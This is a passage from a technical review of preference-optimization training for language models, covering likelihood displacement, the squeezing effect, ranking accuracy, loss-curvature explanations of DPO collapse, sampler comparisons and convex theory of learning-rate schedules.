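For longer answers, the theory leads to a score that anyone can compute before training. Let S_w be the sum of the hidden vectors at all token positions of the preferred answer, and S_l the same sum for the rejected answer. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

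CHES = S_w · S_l − ‖S_w‖²

The theory has a separate coefficient for each pair of positions, and the score sets them all to 1. A higher score should mean more displacement.

To test this, Razin and colleagues sorted preference pairs by score and trained on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. In all three models, training on higher-scoring sets lowered the preferred answers' probabilities more, and training on the lowest-scoring sets raised them. Two simpler measures, the edit distance between the answers and the similarity of their last hidden vectors, did not predict displacement.

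Length could explain part of this result. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the dot products between hidden vectors of different answers were positive, so a long rejected answer tends to have a high score. The two comparison measures don't capture this effect. But length alone can't account for the score's success, because filtering still worked in the safety experiment, where the researchers used a version of the score that corrects for length. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the fall in refusals. Adding a supervised loss to DPO also prevented the fall, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

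### Pushing down an unlikely answer

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a different mechanism, the squeezing effect, which occurs when training lowers a probability that is already small. Suppose the next token has probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and training takes a step of size 1 to make the third token less probable. The gradient raises the logits of the other two tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the first rises by 0.9 and the second by only 0.09. The new probabilities are 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The second token loses about half its probability, though training never targeted it, and the first token gains the probability that the other two lose.

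For one-token answers, this effect cancels because both tokens follow the same prompt, so the upward push on the preferred token contains the same term with the opposite sign. In longer answers, the two pushes act after different prefixes and don't cancel. How much the downward push after one prefix affects predictions after another depends on the network. Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative strength of such influences stays fairly stable during training, and they report experiments that check this. Their assumption is weaker than assuming a constant neural tangent kernel.

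Their experiments used Pythia models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. During DPO, almost every kind of answer they tracked became less probable, including rephrasings of the preferred answer. They also recorded the model's most probable next token after each prefix of the preferred answer. Over eight passes through the data, the combined log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63, a factor of about 5 × 10^21 in probability.

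The theory also suggests training on the rejected answers before DPO, so that they are no longer unlikely when DPO starts to lower their probability. Before DPO, the model with this extra training won 47% of comparisons against the ordinary one. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude 3. Both results show a gain, as the theory predicted.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, describe three related patterns: the rejected answer's probability drops drastically, training becomes unable to raise the preferred answer's probability, and unseen answers become more likely. They explain the first two by differentiating the loss with respect to the two answers' probabilities. The derivative for the rejected answer is larger by a factor of π(y_w)/π(y_l), which is 1,000 if the preferred answer has probability 0.1 and the rejected one 0.0001.

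This ratio does not show that training pushes the rejected answer harder, because a network changes probabilities only through its logits. The derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities are always equal and opposite. The explanation for the third pattern is more convincing. It holds that the preferred answer's probability falls with the rejected one's because the two answers share tokens and phrasing.

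Their toy experiment shows all three patterns. It used a three-layer network with four prompts and ten possible answers, two of which never appeared in the training pairs. The preferred answers first gained probability and then lost it, while the two unseen answers gained. The patterns were milder when both answers in each pair started with a probability of 12%, as if the model had generated them, than when some started at 2%. Ren and Sutherland's theory also predicts milder patterns for answers sampled from the current model.

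### Later tests

In 2026, Luo, Deng and colleagues, in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, traced the squeezing effect to curvature. They study the residual, which is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the target, and split it along the directions of curvature of the loss with respect to the logits. In a direction with curvature λ, one step multiplies the residual by approximately

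1 − ημ(λ + ρλ²)

where μ is the squared length of the hidden vector. Pushing an answer down corresponds to a negative step size η, so the residual grows, and it grows fastest where curvature is high. The term with ρ comes from sharpness-aware minimization, which computes the gradient after a small trial move. (The ρ in this formula includes a scaling factor.) If ημ is −0.1 and λ is 0.5, the residual grows by 5% per step at ρ = 0 but by only 2.5% at ρ = −1.

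The analysis predicts that ρ should share the sign of η, positive for preferred answers and negative for rejected ones. Luo and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B. With sharpness-aware minimization, the preferred answers became more probable, the rejected ones lost probability more slowly, and the model's most probable answer stopped gaining probability. The prediction about ρ was correct, but the theory assumes fixed hidden vectors, so it can't account for the displacement that Razin and colleagues found with one-token answers.

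*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends the analysis to models that process images and text, and links squeezing to rejected answers to which the model already assigns low probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies the analysis to GRPO and defines a score for identifying harmful tokens before each update.

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that the downward push may help DPO generalize better than supervised training, though its effect on win rates is unclear. Removing the push altogether may therefore not be the best fix. Razin, Ren, Luo and their colleagues experimented on language models with at most about 8 billion parameters, so the size of these effects could differ in much larger models.

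### Training that rarely corrects a ranking

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs for which a model gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found that most models trained with RLHF or DPO scored below 60% on common preference datasets.

They compared this with the accuracy of the policy that perfect training would reach, which depends on the reference policy, β and the share of people who prefer each answer. The table shows results on the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a preference dataset. The predicted values are medians over a range of β.

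| Model | Accuracy, whole answers | Predicted | Accuracy, adjusted for length | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

Part of the shortfall on whole answers comes from length, since longer answers have lower probabilities and people often prefer the longer one. But even after adjusting for length, the models do little better than chance. The prediction also assumes perfect training on the tested pairs, but these pairs come from a validation set. The gap therefore reflects both imperfect optimization and imperfect generalization, and it doesn't show that the formula for the optimum is wrong.

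Training can lower the loss without correcting many rankings, because the DPO margin measures a gain over the reference policy. At β = 0.1, a margin of 1 reverses a wrong ranking only if the reference policy's log-probability for the preferred answer was less than 10 below that for the rejected answer, and the log-probabilities of long answers often differ by much more. Chen and colleagues prove that even mild ranking errors in the reference model can be very hard for DPO to correct, and find that training rarely reverses a ranking.

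Low ranking accuracy doesn't always mean that a model writes bad answers. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but moved in opposite directions once the model was far from the reference policy. So neither the loss nor ranking accuracy can replace evaluating the answers the model writes.

### Worse answers at a lower loss

*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) reports an especially clear decline in quality. A 770-million-parameter T5 model was trained to write short summaries, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared them with the starting model's. With DPO's logistic loss, quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the loss kept falling towards zero.

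By the end, training had raised the log-odds of the preferred summaries over the rejected ones by about 73 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 6 × 10^31. At β = 0.1, this gives a DPO margin of 7.3 and a loss of about 0.0007. The probabilities of both kinds of summary had fallen steeply. This collapse happened in a single run on fixed data, so it doesn't have the same cause as the collapse that repeated rounds of training can produce.

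The squared loss, which IPO uses, avoided the collapse. Quality improved about as fast at first and then stayed high. The average change in log-odds was only 4.7, and the probabilities of the summaries fell much less.

Agarwal and colleagues had predicted that the squared loss would do better, using a theorem that assumes bounded log-probabilities, realizability and coverage. If the loss is within ε of its minimum, the average squared error in the log-odds is at most 2ε/c, where c is the curvature of the loss. They report c as 2.0 for the squared loss and 0.00066 for the logistic loss at the end of training. For the same ε, the logistic bound is therefore about 3,000 times worse. (These values measure curvature with respect to β times the log-odds. Converting to log-odds, with the β values they used, makes the ratio about 75,000.)

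The result is consistent with the theory, but other explanations also fit. The logistic loss had such low curvature because the margins had already grown so large, so the low curvature could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. The theorem also compares each trained policy with the ideal policy for its own loss, so a policy closer to its ideal is not necessarily better than one farther from a different ideal.

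A simpler explanation is that the squared loss sets a finite target for each margin, so any theory in which moving too far from the reference policy is harmful predicts the same winner. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) likewise finds that the logistic loss needs a larger β than the squared loss for the same amount of regularization. Agarwal and colleagues tried three values of β for each loss, and 0.1 worked best for the logistic loss, but they did not compare the losses at equal distance from the reference policy. That comparison would help distinguish between the explanations.

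Which of the two losses does better also varies between experiments. DPO did better than IPO in the tests of Yang and colleagues, but worse in those of Gopalan and colleagues. If curvature alone determined the results, IPO's squared loss would do better every time.

All of this is consistent with the convergence theorems, because the loss behaved as they predict. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that DPO has no theoretical guarantee of how much a given fall in the loss raises the expected reward. *Generalized Preference Optimization* similarly gives an example in which gradient descent on a squared penalty may fail to reduce the KL divergence, even though the same policy minimizes both.

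### Do faster samplers make better models?

Shi, Zhou and Du's theorems predict faster convergence with mixed samplers than with uniform sampling. Their simulations on small problems confirmed the difference, which was clear with exact gradients and still visible with noisy ones.

For language models, Shi and colleagues draw some pairs of answers from the current policy. In the remaining pairs, one answer comes from a distribution that exaggerates the changes training has made so far, and the other from a distribution that partly reverses them. They approximate both distributions by mixing the logits of the current and reference policies at each token. They use the same reward model to label the pairs and to compute win rates against the reference policy. The table gives these win rates on held-out prompts after three rounds, averaged over three runs. Hybrid GSHF is an earlier method that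 draws one answer from the current policy and one from the reference policy.

| Method | Corresponding sampler in the theory | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | Uniform | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| On-policy DPO | Uniform | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| Hybrid GSHF | One part of the mixed sampler | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Shi and colleagues' method | Mixed | 80.7% | 84.4% |

The mixed sampler beats ordinary DPO by 7.4 percentage points on the first dataset and 5.4 on the second. But on-policy DPO, which draws both answers from the current policy, gains 5.0 and 4.5 points over ordinary DPO. The convergence theory puts on-policy DPO in the same class as ordinary DPO, so the difference in rates can't explain most of the mixed sampler's improvement. The mixed sampler beats on-policy DPO by 2.4 and 0.9 points. The 0.9-point difference is smaller than the standard deviation between the mixed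 sampler's runs, which was 1.7 points.

Shi and colleagues offer a reason to sample from the current policy. They prove that a policy's shortfall is at most the average error in its implied reward gaps over pairs of answers, one from the optimal policy and one from the current policy, so errors on answers that neither policy would write hardly matter. This result shows where accuracy is useful, but not how fast gradient descent converges.

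Several other theories favour on-policy answers. Ren and Sutherland predict less squeezing with them, because the model gives the rejected answers higher probability. Kim and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that more frequent high-quality answers strengthen the gradient. A separate paper by Shi and colleagues, on the performance gap between RLHF and DPO, shows that the sampler can change where training ends up. In its numerical example, offline DPO settles inside a parameter's allowed range, while online DPO moves to the edge and reaches a better policy.

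Win rates after a few rounds don't show whether a method converges faster or converges to a better solution. After two rounds on Safe-RLHF, all four methods were within two points of each other. After two rounds on Iterative-Prompt, hybrid GSHF led the new sampler by 80.3% to 77.7%. A direct test of the theory would track the error in the implied reward gaps at each step, on a task where the true reward is known.

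### Convex theory and learning-rate schedules

The strongest evidence for idealized theory comes from pretraining. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) compared real loss curves with a bound for convex problems, although a language model's loss is not convex.

They studied two common schedules. The cosine schedule lowers the learning rate gradually throughout training. The other keeps it constant and then lowers it to zero in a final cooldown, during which the loss of real models drops suddenly. The convex bound drops in the same way. For a constant learning rate, the bound on the final loss gap after T steps is

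(DG/√T) · √(1 + 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/(T − 1))

where D is the distance from the starting weights to a comparison point, such as a nearby minimum, and G caps the typical size of the gradient. The sum grows like log T, and a cooldown removes this growth. For 50,000 steps, a cooldown over the last fifth of training lowers the bound by about a quarter.

The theory also improved training. Schaipp and colleagues extended runs of models with 124 and 210 million parameters from 50,000 steps to 100,000 or 200,000. According to the bound, the learning rate should be multiplied by 0.525 or 0.375 after the first phase for these lengths. This change lowered the final loss by about 0.01 compared with keeping the learning rate the same. Getting the same improvement by training longer would have taken roughly 6% or 7% more steps.

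In a second test, they predicted that a schedule that declines from start to finish needs about twice the learning rate of one with a 20% cooldown. Measurements on the smaller model matched the prediction almost perfectly, and the final loss fell from 2.966 to 2.954.

These predictions don't require values for D or G, because both cancel when comparing two schedules. By contrast, many guarantees for preference optimization depend on constants that are unknown or extremely large. The match with training also depends on the choice of theorem, since the loss curves resemble a bound on the last step of training but not a standard bound on the best step so far.

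Schaipp and colleagues can't explain why a convex theory describes a non-convex problem so well. Their theorem covers only stochastic gradient descent, so it can't predict differences between optimizers, and most of their runs used AdamW. The match between theory and training is evidence that a theory can predict accurately despite a false assumption, but not that convex theory will be right about other aspects of training.

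Preference training allows the same kind of test. For log-linear policies, the theory of DPO predicts that a smaller β doesn't slow gradient descent if the step size scales as 1/β². Cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01 should therefore raise the best learning rate about a hundredfold. With Adam, which largely cancels the overall scale of the gradient, the increase should be closer to tenfold. A developer could check this with a few short runs, and could also check whether the factor of two between schedules carries over from pretraining.

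Such a test would be harder to interpret than it is in pretraining. Schaipp and colleagues compare the bound with the loss on new text, which stays close to the training loss when a model sees each text only once. Preference datasets are smaller, and developers may go through them several times, so the two losses can differ more. Even an accurate prediction of the DPO loss would not have revealed the collapse in the summarization experiment, where the loss kept falling long after the summaries had started to get worse.
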